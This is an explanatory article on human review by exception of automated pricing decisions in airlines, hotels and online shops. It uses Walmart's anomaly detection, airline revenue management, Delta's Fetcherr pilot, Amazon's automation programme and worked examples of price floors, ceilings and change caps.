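# Human Review by Exception in High-Volume Automated Pricing

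## What review by exception is

Review by exception is a way of supervising automated decisions in which software makes every decision and a person reviews only the few that a test flags as unusual. Airlines, hotels and online shops use it for prices. An airline or hotel typically runs a revenue management system, which forecasts demand for a fixed stock of seats or rooms and sets the prices or fare classes on offer. An online seller is more likely to run a repricer, which changes the seller's prices automatically, usually in response to competitors' prices. Either system can produce far more prices than the staff can read.

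*Anomaly Detection for an E-commerce Pricing System* (Ramakrishnan and Li, 2019) reports that Walmart's online shop makes more than a million price updates a day, in a catalogue of tens of millions of products. At 30 seconds a price, reviewing one day's updates would take about 8,300 hours, which is a full shift for more than a thousand people every day. Reviewing the 100,000 daily updates to Walmart's own costs would take another 830 hours.

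Thirty seconds is also too short to check a price properly, which may require finding an invoice or a competitor's page. In the two months after Walmart launched its daily check, the system sent out 5,205 alerts and staff resolved 1,625 of them, or about 27 a day. Operators call this number their review capacity, meaning how many flagged cases the available staff can examine in a given time. It is tiny compared with the number of prices, so how well the review works depends almost entirely on how the software chooses the cases.

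### Where the idea comes from

The principle is older than computers. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911), an engineer who wrote on factory organisation, described the head of a big firm "swamped at his desk" under letters and reports, each of which he thinks he should initial. Taylor proposed what he called the exception principle, in which an assistant goes carefully over summary reports covering the whole business and points out whatever departs from past averages or standards, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then see the state of the business in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on policy.

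Later writers called this management by exception, which is also the title of Bittel's (1964) book on simplifying the manager's job. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), an article on air traffic control, traces how engineers who studied the supervision of automatic equipment adopted the principle in the 1970s and gave the assistant's job to a computer.

Taylor's assistant read everything and could notice things that nobody had told him to look for. A computer only compares a few measurements with set values, so somebody has to define an exception beforehand. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that the management literature had hardly tried to do this, and proposed "a significant change with an identifiable cause". Software can usually test whether a change is significant, but finding the cause is mostly left to a person.

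Dekker and Woods draw a different distinction that is useful for pricing. They call it an anomaly when the process departs from what people expect, and an exception when whoever is in charge of the process is handling it badly. A competitor halving its price is an anomaly. If that price was a typing error and the repricer follows it down, that is an exception, which is what the seller wants to hear about. A test on price changes detects only anomalies, so it will flag a sound clearance sale and miss a bad decision that barely moves the price.

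### One pass through the loop

In a hypothetical case, a shop buys a kettle for $20 and sells it for $30 because its software adds 50% to cost. Somebody at the distributor then enters the cost as $12. When the software receives the new cost, it computes a price of $18.

The pricing system then applies the hard limits, which are floors, ceilings or maximum changes that a price may not cross without human action. This shop has set a floor of $15 for the kettle, so $18 passes. The system then runs the test, which in this shop measures the change since yesterday. If the change reaches the test's threshold of 30%, the test raises a flag, a mark that sends a price, forecast or input to a person. The kettle's price has dropped by 40%, so it gets a flag.

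The software will flag other products that morning too, so it ranks the flags. Walmart ranks largely by estimated loss, which for an underpriced item is roughly the price gap times the number of units in stock. For 400 kettles and a $12 gap, the estimate is $4,800, which probably puts the kettle near the top of a small shop's list. A person opens the case, finds the invoice and corrects the cost to $20, and the software sets the price back to $30.

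The shop then replaces the wrong cost with the right one and records that the flag pointed to a real error. It can use that record to adjust the test. At Walmart, the reviewers' verdicts become training data for the detection models, which the company retrains weekly.

The reviewer could also have typed $30 over the $18. That would be an override, a person's replacement of the system's price, forecast or availability decision. It corrects the price but leaves the cost at $12, so the software will compute $18 again when the override lapses, and a bundle that includes the kettle will also be priced too low. Reviewing a price is therefore a different job from reviewing the data behind it, and a flag on the price may be only the first sign of a problem in the data. Walmart built its system to find wrong costs and competitor prices as well as wrong prices. In a revenue management system, the price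 often depends on a forecast, so an airline analyst who corrects the expected demand for a flight may change many fares at once.

### Holding a price, or raising an alert

The kettle may have been on sale at $18 while the reviewer looked for the invoice, depending on whether the shop uses holds or alerts. A hold keeps a price from going live until someone has looked at it, while an alert tells someone about a price that customers can already see.

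Walmart checked prices both as they changed and once a day. The first check had less than a millisecond for each price and blocked only the highest-priority cases. When it blocked a price, the item kept its old one, and a specialist in that category of goods received a message to correct the problem or set a price by hand. The daily check covered the whole catalogue at current prices and sent the worst cases to a support team with a fixed daily capacity.

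The reason to hold a price for review is that a wrong one can do damage before a later check catches it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) briefing on human oversight, treats the interval before an output takes effect as the critical time for a person to step in. Ramakrishnan and Li give the example of a download code for a computer game, where a wrong price can cause large losses within minutes and the seller cannot undo the sales. A daily check would come too late. *Management by Exception*, a trade column in Hospitality Technology, criticizes older reporting tools in hotels and restaurants for the same delay. Their reports arrived the next business day, when a manager could only use them to see how the business had done.

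If a held price was right, the shop keeps selling at the outdated one until someone reviews the case. If nobody does, the hold works as an automatic rejection. This was a problem at Walmart, where staff did not thoroughly review the alerts that came with blocked prices, and only some of those alerts led to a correction.

Arrangements for review by exception differ in what happens when no one gets round to a flag. Three levels of the ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, reprinted in Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), describe the possible outcomes. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves, so an unread flag leaves the old price in place. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the new price before it goes live. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person, so the new price is already live. Prices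 without a flag fall at higher levels, where people learn of a decision only if they ask, or not at all. A shop that reviews by exception therefore runs several levels of automation at once, and "a human reviews our prices" is true of only a few of them.

Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm that hands a case to a person at a fixed threshold typically does so too early or too late. They gave four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a simulated airspace in which aircraft chose their own routes, and then had one aircraft lose its radio. The controllers considered several ways to intervene but agreed on none. Acting early was hard to justify on the evidence they had, and by the time they had more, it was hard to do anything useful. The study is small, exploratory and untimed, so it shows that the dilemma exists but provides little evidence of how common it is. I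 would expect the dilemma to be milder in pricing when the seller can hold a new price for review, because yesterday's price can usually stay up for an hour, while an aircraft can't be paused. That advantage is lost if the alert concerns a price that is already live.

### Counting what the test gets right

A test can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a flag on a correct price or input, and a missed error is a wrong price or input that raised no flag. The invented counts below show one day's prices in a shop where someone has checked whether each price was correct.

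| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| No flag | 40 | 99,760 | 99,800 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all prices that are wrong before any checking, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged prices that are actually wrong, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. Recall is the share of wrong prices that the test flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Reviewers spend time on the 140 false alarms, and the 40 missed errors go live without review.

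Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this test. It classifies 99.82% of the prices correctly, but a test that never flagged a price would score 99.9%.

The base rate matters more than people tend to expect. If only 10 of the 100,000 prices were wrong and the test worked as well as before, it would catch 6 of them and still raise about 140 false alarms. Precision would fall from 30% to 4%, while recall would stay at 60%. Ramakrishnan and Li saw the same effect in real data. They set errors at 0.1% of their test set, a share they thought reasonable, and then removed correct items until errors made up as much as 25%. Every model did worse when errors were rarer. A vendor's figures from a sample with a high share of errors will therefore overstate how well the product works when errors are rare.

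In a working system, the operator sees only the top row of the table. Walmart could calculate precision from its reviewers' verdicts, but not recall, because nobody knew how many errors went unflagged.

Even precision depends on what the reviewers count as an error. Of Walmart's 1,625 resolved alerts, staff marked 756 as false alarms, which gives a precision of 53.5% against a target of 80%. (The paper's text also gives 836 false alarms, which doesn't match the percentage.) The developers rechecked 100 of these false alarms and judged that about 49 were real errors. Usually, the price and cost were right but the competitor's price in the data was wrong, so reviewers had seen nothing to fix. Applying that rate to all 756 raises precision to 76.2%.

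The higher figure deserves some caution. With a sample of 100, the true figure could be anywhere from about 72% to 81%, and the people who rechecked the verdicts had built the system. They rechecked only the alerts that staff had marked as false alarms, so any mistakes among those marked as real errors would lower the figure.

### The assumption underneath

Review by exception relies on the assumption that costly errors look unusual on the measurement the test uses. If they do, a recall of 60% may be tolerable, because most of the missed errors cost little. Otherwise, reviewers spend their time on unusual-looking prices while costly errors go through.

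The EDPS lists as flawed an assumption similar to this one, that automated systems will hand atypical cases to a person. According to its briefing, a system may have no mechanism for doing so, even when it registers high uncertainty. The briefing's examples concern decisions about people, such as welfare claims, but a repricer without a test for bad cost data has the same gap.

Walmart's results support the assumption only for the kinds of error that people or software had found before. The best models found more than 94% of the errors in the test set. But staff had happened to notice about two thirds of the known errors over the years, and the detection system itself had flagged the rest. An error that nobody noticed and no test flagged could not be labeled as an error in the set.

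Later sections test the assumption on small errors spread over many prices and on wrong prices that look normal. As an example of the first, suppose the distributor had mistakenly entered the kettle's cost as $18. The price would have dropped by 10%, to $27, a change well under the threshold. The loss on one kettle would be small, but the same fault across ten thousand products could add up to a large one. As an example of the second, suppose the cost really rose to $35 but the update never arrived. The price would stay at $30 and the shop would lose $5 on every sale, but a test that measures change would not flag the price.

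## Who decides what in airlines, hotels and online shops

The kettle shop sets its price by adding 50% to cost, so a reviewer has only two numbers to check. An airline calculates the fare a customer sees in a series of steps, and its staff can change almost all of them. Hotels use a similar process, although a hotel may let the software publish rates automatically on some dates and wait for a person's approval on others. An online seller may be a retailer with a support team, or one person who writes a few rules and leaves them to run unattended.

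### How an airline decides which fares to offer

Airline staff traditionally draw up a list of fare classes in advance, each with its own fare and conditions, such as whether the ticket is refundable. Two passengers in identical seats may have bought different classes. The revenue management system controls which classes are on sale at any moment, so when it closes the $120 class, the cheapest ticket may rise to $180 even though no one has changed a fare.

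The system makes this decision with a bid price, an estimate of what the airline gives up by selling one more seat now. Suppose the forecast gives a 60% chance that a later customer will pay $250 for the last seat on a flight. Selling that seat today gives up $150 on average, so the bid price is $150. The $180 class stays open and the $120 class closes. If the forecast chance rises to 80%, the bid price becomes $200 and the $180 class closes as well. If that forecast is wrong, every fare on the list is still correct, so a person who checks only the fares will miss the error.

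American Airlines began research on controlling seat availability by computer in the early 1960s. According to *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992), the problem was too large to solve at once, so the company split it into three. Overbooking sets how many tickets to sell beyond the number of seats, discount allocation sets how many seats to sell at a discount, and traffic management chooses between passengers who want different journeys over the same flight, such as a local passenger and one with a connection. The combined answers determined how many seats to offer in each class. American estimated that the models had earned it $1.4 billion over three years and expected more than $500 million a year from then on. These estimates don't separate out the contribution of the staff who worked with the models.

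### Where airline analysts can step in

*Revenue management systems as symbiotic analytics systems* (Schütze, Cleophas and Tarafdar, 2020) gives the most detailed account of who does what. It is a field study of an established airline that was replacing its software. The airline's system controlled ticket offers for more than 6,000 departures a day. One of the researchers worked there as an analyst for three months and then spent over a year in the IT department. The team also interviewed four analysts and read the internal manuals. The study covers only one airline and does not count how often analysts changed anything.

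The division of tasks, slightly condensed, looked like this:

| Step | Software | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | No automated task | Define the fare classes and enter the fares |
| Forecast | Estimates past demand from sales, then predicts demand, customers' choice of class and cancellations | Choose a starting point for new routes and adjust each prediction |
| Optimisation | Computes bid prices, adjusted fares and overbooking limits | Adjust all three |
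| Inventory | Opens and closes fare classes | Open or close them by hand |
| Reporting | Records offers and bookings | Exclude misleading data |

Analysts set fares mostly by hand because the airline believes the work depends on market knowledge and strategy. They look at competing offers, how often the airline flies a route and the local economy, and they work closely with the sales department for that market.

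The forecast starts from past bookings, which understate demand. A customer who wanted the $120 class on a day when it was closed either paid more or went away, and the sales record doesn't show which. The software estimates the missing demand. This is the only automated task for which the researchers list no manual counterpart, though they mention that analysts can change its settings. The software then predicts how many people will want to fly, which classes they will choose and how many will cancel. Analysts can mark a trade fair or a school holiday, or permanently change the expected level of demand when a competitor enters the market. A new route has no history, so an analyst picks a similar route, and the software uses that route's sales until the new one has enough of its own.

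At the optimisation step, analysts can multiply a bid price by a factor, add an amount to it, or set a floor or ceiling for it. They can also change what the researchers call adjusted fares, which correct for customers who trade down. Suppose that opening the $120 class would bring in one new customer but lead another to switch from the $180 class. The airline would collect $240 from two people instead of $180 from one, so the extra seat would earn $60, and the system would compare that amount with the bid price. If three customers traded down for every new one, the extra seat would lose the airline $60. A class with a negative adjusted fare stays closed unless an analyst overrides it. Analysts can write rules for such overrides based on the number of bookings or the days left before departure.

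The inventory step is the last point where a person can overrule the software. An analyst can close a class on one flight regardless of the earlier calculations, or confirm bookings from the waiting list. Analysts intervene, for instance, when another flight has been cancelled or the airline wants to keep seats for loyal customers.

An analyst can correct the data that airline pricing software uses instead of changing a price. After a strike, for example, the analyst can remove the affected days so that the software doesn't treat them as a sign of weak demand when it prices future flights.

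Because people can intervene at every step, they can also undo each other's work. Under the airline's old arrangement, one department set fares and adjusted forecasts, and a second handled bid prices and availability. The second could overrule the first but had no access to the detailed forecast. When its analysts saw unexpected availability, they alerted the forecasters, who weren't always familiar with the optimisation settings. Some flags therefore came from colleagues later in the process, who often couldn't trace the cause of the problem they had noticed.

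Under the new arrangement, market analysts took over fares and customers' choice between classes, while leg analysts took over the expected number of customers, the bid prices and the inventory for each flight. A leg analyst who found an odd bid price could now look for the cause directly in the demand forecast. But if the cause lay in how customers choose, the analyst still had to ask one or more market analysts, since one flight can be part of many journeys.

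The number of analysts stayed the same. People at the airline believed that the better software would eventually need fewer adjustments. Schütze and her co-authors had no figures to settle the matter, but they doubted it, because airlines employ analysts to find the software's flaws and the analysts have become very good at it.

### Judging an analyst's change

The forecasting analysts told the researchers they found it hard to judge whether a forecast was correct and how the system would react if they changed it. They also couldn't say afterwards what would have happened without their change. For example, an analyst might raise the expected demand for a flight, which closes the cheap classes, and the plane might then leave 90% full at good fares. Without the change, it might have left full at lower fares and earned more, or less. Each flight departs only once, so its results can't show whether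 the change raised revenue. Finding out whether overrides raise revenue on average requires comparing many flights, which belongs with the review of flagged prices.

The software vendor FLYR describes part of the same difficulty in *Analysts Leverage Technology to Go Beyond Revenue Management*. It says that analysts in typical systems raise or lower the remaining demand without knowing how this will affect the price, because the system calculates the price later. FLYR's product lets an analyst change the price directly, for example by adding $10 on a set of flights. The analyst sees the new price at once but still can't see what the flights would have earned at the old one.

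FLYR also claims that analysts often agree with at least 90% of its system's prices and that the system flags the remaining flights for them. It does not explain how it measured this. Agreement is also weak evidence that a price is right if, as the field study suggests, experienced analysts find it hard to judge prices.

The company's description of ordinary practice is more useful, although it too comes from a seller. An analyst typically looks after 20 to 40 markets and often has no time for flights that leave in 120 to 200 days. Many airlines therefore apply blanket rules to that period, and a rule may stay in place for months without review. The weak point here is a rule set by a person, and a test that measures change won't flag it.

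### Delta and Fetcherr

Delta Air Lines has been testing software that could merge several of these steps. Jackson (2025), in *Delta Uses AI to Set Personalised Prices for Some Flights*, reports that a pricing team at Delta usually sets the fare levels and a revenue management team decides how many seats to sell at each. In November 2024, Glen Hauenstein, then Delta's president, told investors that he expected the two jobs to merge and an AI "super analyst" to do them around the clock. The software came from Fetcherr, an Israeli company, and priced 1% of Delta's inventory at the time. By July 2025 it priced about 3% of domestic flights, and Delta was aiming for 20% of its tickets by the end of the year.

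That month Delta told reporters that it maintained "strict safeguards" to comply with federal law. A spokesperson had not said whether those safeguards were human or automated by the time Fortune published *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025). Two weeks later, in a letter to three senators, Delta (2025) called the software a "decision-support tool" and said that its analysts "oversee and fine-tune the recommendations". In a letter from the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), members of the House of Representatives complained that Delta had answered none of the senators' substantive questions.

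"Oversee and fine-tune" could mean that analysts approve each fare before it goes on sale, correct fares already on sale, or adjust the software's settings and look only at unusual results. The first is implausible for the whole network because, according to the same Delta letter, tens of millions of fares are on sale at any given time. Even 3% of ten million fares is 300,000, which would take 2,500 hours to read once at 30 seconds each. However, the letter described a pilot, where close supervision is easier than in full use.

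Delta's statements in 2026 have not settled the question. In August its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said on a podcast that he prefers the term "augmented intelligence", that trust and governance are really important, and that the technology will make Delta's people "smarter and better". Leff (2026), in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*, quotes these remarks and interprets Delta's plans as replacing slow human decisions with constant machine-made ones, but the quoted remarks don't cover who approves a fare. According to Delta's account in Xataka's *Las aerolíneas están a un paso de empezar a meter precios dinámicos*, a Spanish report from the same month, the system uses aggregate demand to adjust how many seats are available at each price level. If so, it performs at least the optimisation and inventory steps.

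In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Delta, Walmart and other companies to explain how they use personal data in pricing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (2026), Delta replied that it has no fare product that targets customers with individual offers based on such data. That doesn't establish whether people review its fares, because a system that uses no personal data could still run without review. Delta has said publicly that its analysts can change what Fetcherr's software recommends. It has not said what share of the recommendations they review, or whether it holds fares until they have done so.

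### Hotels

A hotel can set one base rate for each night and derive its other rates from it, for example by taking 10% off for members. Hospitality Net's *How Automations Helps Revenue Teams Manage By Exception*, adapted from a white paper by the software company Duetto, contrasts this older method with setting a separate rate for each combination of room type and customer group, up to a year ahead. With six room types and five customer groups, a hotel would have 30 rates a night and 10,950 a year. Someone has to enter them in the property management system, where the hotel keeps its rates and bookings, unless the revenue management system sends them there automatically.

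Separate rates can also make errors harder to notice. A wrong base rate makes every rate for that night wrong, and somebody at the front desk will probably notice. When the software prices each room type independently, the suite rate can be wrong for one customer group on one night while the other rates look fine.

The revenue manager of a hypothetical hotel might let the system publish rates by itself on most dates, but require her approval for the five nights of a trade fair. She also asks for a notification whenever bookings for any date run well ahead of the forecast, though this doesn't hold the new rate back. On an ordinary Tuesday, the system raises a room from $140 to $150 without anyone reviewing the change. For a trade fair night it recommends $260, but the room stays at $220 until she accepts the new rate or types another, even if she is on holiday. The hold depends on the date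 instead of on a flag, so it applies even if the recommendation looks unremarkable.

Duetto recommends dividing dates this way because in certain parts of the year one Tuesday looks much like the next. It says staff should leave those nights to the software and spend their time on high-demand nights, when they may have information the software lacks. The company adds that a hotel should automate only once it trusts the forecasts and recommendations and finds them accurate. But it gives no measure of accuracy, and a shorter version on its site, *Manage by exception*, omits the condition. A hotel could test the condition by letting the system make recommendations for a few months while staff still set the rates, then comparing its forecasts with the rooms sold.

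Kelly McGuire, a consultant at the firm ZS, argues that pricing systems get better at predicting and pricing something the more often it has appeared in the data. But McGuire (2024), in *Three Things Revenue Managers Want You to Know*, also says that these systems are not at their best when "identifying and managing exceptions", which is the revenue manager's job. Duetto, by contrast, promises that its software will help staff find the days that need their judgment. If McGuire is right, a hotel that relies on its system to choose cases for review is using it for a task it does less well.

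The two views are compatible up to a point, because only some exceptions show up in the data. If a concert has sold out and fans are booking rooms, the system can detect the unusual number of bookings and notify someone. If the band announced the concert ten minutes ago, the forecast still shows an ordinary Tuesday and the first fans get their rooms at $140. Only a person who has read the announcement can add that night to the list of dates that need approval. Renovations can also be missing from the data. McGuire points out that the number of available rooms is a key component of pricing. If a hotel with 120 rooms closes 20 for repairs and nobody updates the system, it will set prices as though all 120 were available.

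A person may also have to defend a rate that looks wrong. Duetto gives the example of a hotel that accepts lower occupancy until shortly before a busy night because the revenue manager expects strong late demand. The rate seems too high to an owner who sees empty rooms. If the manager is right, a flag on slow bookings would be a false alarm, but no one can tell from the booking figures alone whether she is right.

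In a survey that McGuire conducted with a hotel sales and marketing association, revenue managers spent less than half their time on generating revenue. Forecasts and budgets took nearly 12 full weeks a year, and McGuire wonders whether anyone is pricing the hotels during those weeks. Managers may therefore have much less time for reviews in budget season, and a date that needs approval may wait a long time.

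There is little evidence on hotels from people who don't sell or advise on these systems. Duetto relies on remarks from its customers. One, at Mohegan Sun, says the company used to depend on somebody manually spotting nights that were filling too quickly, and now leaves this to the system. McGuire's survey measured how staff spend their time, which is weak evidence of whether the published rates were right.

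### Amazon and "Hands off the Wheel"

A large online retailer can employ people to check its catalogue, as Walmart did with its support team. It also has to decide how freely they may overrule the software. Amazon restricted this freedom step by step.

TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, dates the programme to 2012. Amazon's leaders had begun to ask whether the company still needed its vendor managers to forecast demand, order stock and negotiate with brands. Textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but the team had 20 million to cover. The developers tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the outcome with the human staff's results. Once the predictions were good enough, they appeared in the vendor managers' software as advice.

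In 2015 the programme was named "Hands off the Wheel", and the system's advice became the default decision. Senior managers set high targets for the share of decisions that staff should leave entirely to the system. They discouraged manual changes, and some changes needed approval from a category manager, a senior executive in charge of a group of products.

Employees gave Bloomberg a similar account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). At first they could easily override the system. For example, a manager could order more stock than the algorithm forecast if a brand was planning a big advertising campaign. Later, employees had to justify each override and became reluctant to make them. Both accounts rely on current and former staff, some of them anonymous. Their examples mostly concern stock orders, although both include pricing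 among the tasks Amazon automated.

The restrictions may have been sensible. If the software is right more often than staff are, making staff justify overrides will prevent many bad changes. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model" than the manual work it replaced. Amazon says on its website that the programme frees staff to build new products.

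The rule also prevents some good changes, particularly corrections of small errors. Someone who suspects a $50 error won't spend half an hour writing a justification and then wait for an executive, but probably would for a $50,000 error.

Requiring a justification also makes the number of overrides hard to interpret, because it will fall both when the software improves and when overriding it becomes more trouble. Amazon's targets for untouched decisions have the same problem, since a team can meet them by not checking the software's decisions.

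Amazon discovered one fault because a person found a result implausible. According to TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, the system was forecasting white socks badly. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, could not believe that white socks were hard to forecast and ordered a review of the input data. Amazon turned out to have 58,000 colour categories, because sellers and staff had spelled colours in so many ways. Once Amazon standardised them, the forecasts went back to normal.

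### Marketplace sellers

Other businesses also sell on Amazon's marketplace, and they set their own prices. By 2015 they were selling more by value than Amazon's own retail team, according to Bloomberg's sources. A small seller is unlikely to have a support team. The owner writes a rule in repricing software, which applies it day and night.

Suppose the owner of the kettle shop sells on a marketplace and sets the repricer to stay one cent below the cheapest competitor. At 1 a.m. a competitor types $13 instead of $31. The repricer cuts the kettle to $12.99, although it cost the shop $20. If the shop sells eight an hour until the owner wakes at 7 a.m., it sells 48 kettles and loses $336.48 before fees. An alert at 1:01 a.m. would have been accurate, but it would not have helped because the owner was asleep. A hold would have kept the old price up until morning, and a price floor of $20 would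 have prevented the loss without anyone waking up.

In this arrangement the owner makes the important decisions when writing the rule and setting its limits. By the time of the morning check, customers have already bought the kettles, so the check is closer to an investigation than a review.

### How long a wrong price can wait

The time available for review depends on how quickly customers buy. A flight that leaves in six months may sell only a few seats this week, so the airline may have lost little if an analyst doesn't find Monday's bad forecast until Friday. A popular product online can sell hundreds of units in that time.

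The size of the stock limits the loss from a price that is too low. If all 180 seats on a plane are priced $60 too low, the airline loses at most $10,800 on that flight, although the same forecast error may affect hundreds of other flights. A shop can lose money on every kettle in its warehouse, and a seller of download codes may have no stock limit to cap its loss.

When a price is too high, holding a cut for review costs most shops little but can cost an airline or hotel a lot at the last minute. A kettle that doesn't sell today can sell next week, whereas an empty seat or room is worth nothing once the plane has left or the night is over.

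| | What people review | Time available | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Forecasts, bid prices and the fare classes on offer | Often weeks for distant flights, hours just before departure | Cheap sales use up seats that later customers would have paid more for, and one forecast error can affect many flights |
| Hotel | Rates for chosen dates, plus events and room counts that the system may not have | Months for a known event, minutes or hours after a surprise announcement | Rooms for busy nights sell too cheaply, or stay empty if the rate is too high |
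| Online retailer | Flagged prices, costs and competitors' prices | Minutes for fast-selling or digital goods, perhaps a day for slow ones | A loss on every unit sold until someone corrects the price or the stock runs out |
| Marketplace seller | The repricer's rules beforehand and the sales afterwards | None overnight, unless the software holds the price | The same loss per unit, for as long as the owner is asleep or busy |

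## Setting price floors, ceilings and limits on change

A hard limit is the simplest control on automated prices because the software only has to compare two numbers. The difficult parts are choosing the limit and deciding which system should check prices against it.

### A floor based on costs

Manny_Amazon, a moderator on Amazon's seller forum, calculates the minimum price by adding the item's cost, Amazon's fees and the smallest profit the seller wants (*"Listing deactivated due to potential pricing error" but other sellers are allowed*).

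Suppose the kettle costs $20, Amazon takes 15% of the sale price and the owner wants at least $2 per kettle. At the usual price of $30 the fee is $4.50, so the formula gives a floor of $26.50. This is slightly too high, because the fee shrinks as the price falls. The exact floor F satisfies F = 20 + 0.15F + 2, so F = 22 / 0.85, which rounds up to $25.89.

The floor depends on which costs the owner remembers to include. If the shop also pays $3 for delivery, the floor rises to $29.42, just under the normal price. A $20 floor would cover the purchase price but not the fee, so the shop would lose $3 on every sale at that price.

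A price floor prevents an item from being listed for a penny, and it stops a repricer from following a competitor's typing error down to $12.99. It doesn't catch a price that is too low but still profitable, such as $26 when every other shop charges $40.

The floor's reliability also depends on the source of the cost figure. If the software calculates the floor from the distributor's mistaken cost of $12, the floor drops to $16.48 and the wrong price of $18 passes. A floor of $25.89 that the owner entered by hand would have blocked it.

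Floors block some correct prices too. To clear the last few kettles at $15, the owner has to lower the floor. If nobody raises it again, the next delivery of kettles will have almost no protection.

### A ceiling based on past sales

A price ceiling can stop a repricer from following the price of a competitor that has run out of stock, according to the pricing software company Wiser. Such a competitor may raise its price sharply to avoid sales, instead of removing the product. A repricer that follows the increase will lose sales even though its own shop has plenty of stock.

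A ceiling depends on what customers might reasonably pay, so costs are little help in setting it. One method is to take the highest price at which the product sold well in the past year and add a margin. If the kettle sold well at $36 before Christmas, a 25% margin gives a ceiling of $45. The size of the margin is a judgment, because a smaller one would block more genuine price rises and a larger one would let more wrong prices through.

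Sellers may skip the ceiling because a price that is too high rarely produces an obvious loss, as customers just buy elsewhere. Amazon's free repricer requires a minimum price but not a maximum. In *Automate pricing*, Amazon promises that if the seller sets no maximum, the tool will keep prices from going "significantly higher than recent prices". Amazon's guide to the tool still advises sellers to consider setting one.

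That default has a weakness if recent prices are drifting, because it moves with them, while a fixed ceiling doesn't. For example, a price that rises by 0.5% a day is 35% higher after 60 days, but only about 15% above its average over those 60 days.

### A cap on change

A cap on change limits how far a new price can move from an old one. With a cap of 30% a day, a $30 kettle can be priced anywhere from $21 to $39 the next day, so the cap would block both $12.99 and $18. The cap uses no cost data, so a wrong cost record can't weaken it.

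However, the permitted range moves with the price. Without exceeding the cap, seven daily cuts of 30% would take the kettle from $30 to $2.47, and seven daily rises of 30% would take it to $188.25.

The shop also has to cap the total change over a period of time instead of the size of each change. With a limit of 5% per change, a repricer that runs every 15 minutes can cut the price 96 times in a day, which would bring $30 down to 22 cents.

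Some US state laws on price rises in emergencies avoid this problem by measuring from a fixed base, so several small rises count the same as one large rise with the same total. According to Amazon's *Important information regarding price gouging*, these laws generally start from the average price before the emergency, and some cap the rise at a fixed amount such as 10%.

A cap can also block a correction. If the wrong $18 price has gone live, restoring it to $30 is a 67% increase, which exceeds the cap. Anyone restoring a known good price needs a way around the cap.

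The table shows the effect of each limit on its own for a kettle that starts at $30. The limits are a hand-typed floor of $25.89, a ceiling of $45 and a 30% cap on daily price changes.

| What happens | Floor | Ceiling | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor's typing error pulls the price to $12.99 | Blocks | Passes | Blocks |
| The distributor enters the cost as $12, giving a price of $18 | Blocks | Passes | Blocks |
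| The distributor enters the cost as $18, giving a price of $27 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A competitor runs out of stock and pulls the price to $42 | Passes | Passes | Blocks |
| The price climbs 15% a day for five days, to about $60 | Passes | Blocks on day three | Passes |
| The cost rises to $35 but the update never arrives | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Catching the two errors that pass all three limits requires other methods, such as statistical flags that compare a price with what is normal for the product. An airline's mistake fare can also pass the limits if it looks like an ordinary sale.

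Someone also has to decide what the software does when a price reaches a limit. It can set the price at the limit, keep the old price or take the product off sale. After the competitor's 1 a.m. typing error, a repricer that stops at the floor will sell kettles for $25.89 all night. That gives up $4.11 on each kettle and is still far more expensive than the competitor, so keeping the old price of $30 would be better. Taking the product off sale would lose the night's sales, which may be acceptable for a download code but probably isn't for a kettle.

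### Amazon's pricing-error check

Amazon applies its own limits to sellers' prices on its marketplace. In the forum thread *Fix Price Alerts*, Seller_8Wsckn3UoR095 quotes the company's examples of a pricing error: a price below the seller's stated minimum, a price above the stated maximum, and a price significantly higher than recent prices on or off Amazon.

Amazon's *Potential pricing errors offer deactivation notification in Pricing Health* adds that the check takes account of the Featured Offer price, the price of the offer a customer gets by clicking "Add to Cart". Amazon notifies the seller of a potential error and, in more serious cases, may deactivate the listing, which takes the product off sale. The seller can then review the case on the Pricing Health page and change the price, which may reactivate the listing.

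The announcement doesn't say how far a price must be from the reference before Amazon deactivates it. Amazon's *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide*, written for software developers, lists reference prices that a notification may contain, including the Featured Offer price, a competitive price from outside Amazon, the average selling price over 60 days and the highest price that Amazon's own retail business charged in the past 14 days.

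Small differences in how a seller and Amazon define the price can matter. In *Potential High Pricing Error*, a moderator tells Seller_kCQyfTeKnf6eX that Amazon includes shipping costs when it compares prices. Another moderator tells Seller_jHggFW7LaGppi that the minimum must be lower than the sale price and the business price, and the maximum must be higher than both. For example, a 10% business discount on a $28 kettle lowers the price to $25.20, which is below the $25.89 floor even though the ordinary price is above it.

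Sellers complain that Amazon often deactivates listings whose prices are correct. In *Listing de-activated due to potential high pricing error*, Seller_GK5kQEXpZI6fr describes a product with a recommended price of £149 that other retailers sold for about that much. Amazon's reference price was £50, less than the seller had paid. Another seller replied that Amazon itself had last sold the product at £50. If so, Amazon was judging other sellers' prices against its own clearance price. In *Fix Potential Low Price Error, But Price Isn't Low*, Seller_G8SwOKeV38bb2 reports that thousands of more than 12,000 listings were inactive, although the prices were within the limits the seller had set.

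The sellers' complaints are unverified anecdotes, and a seller whose typing error Amazon caught has little reason to post about it. The complaints show how a reference price can go wrong, but they can't establish what share of deactivations are false alarms.

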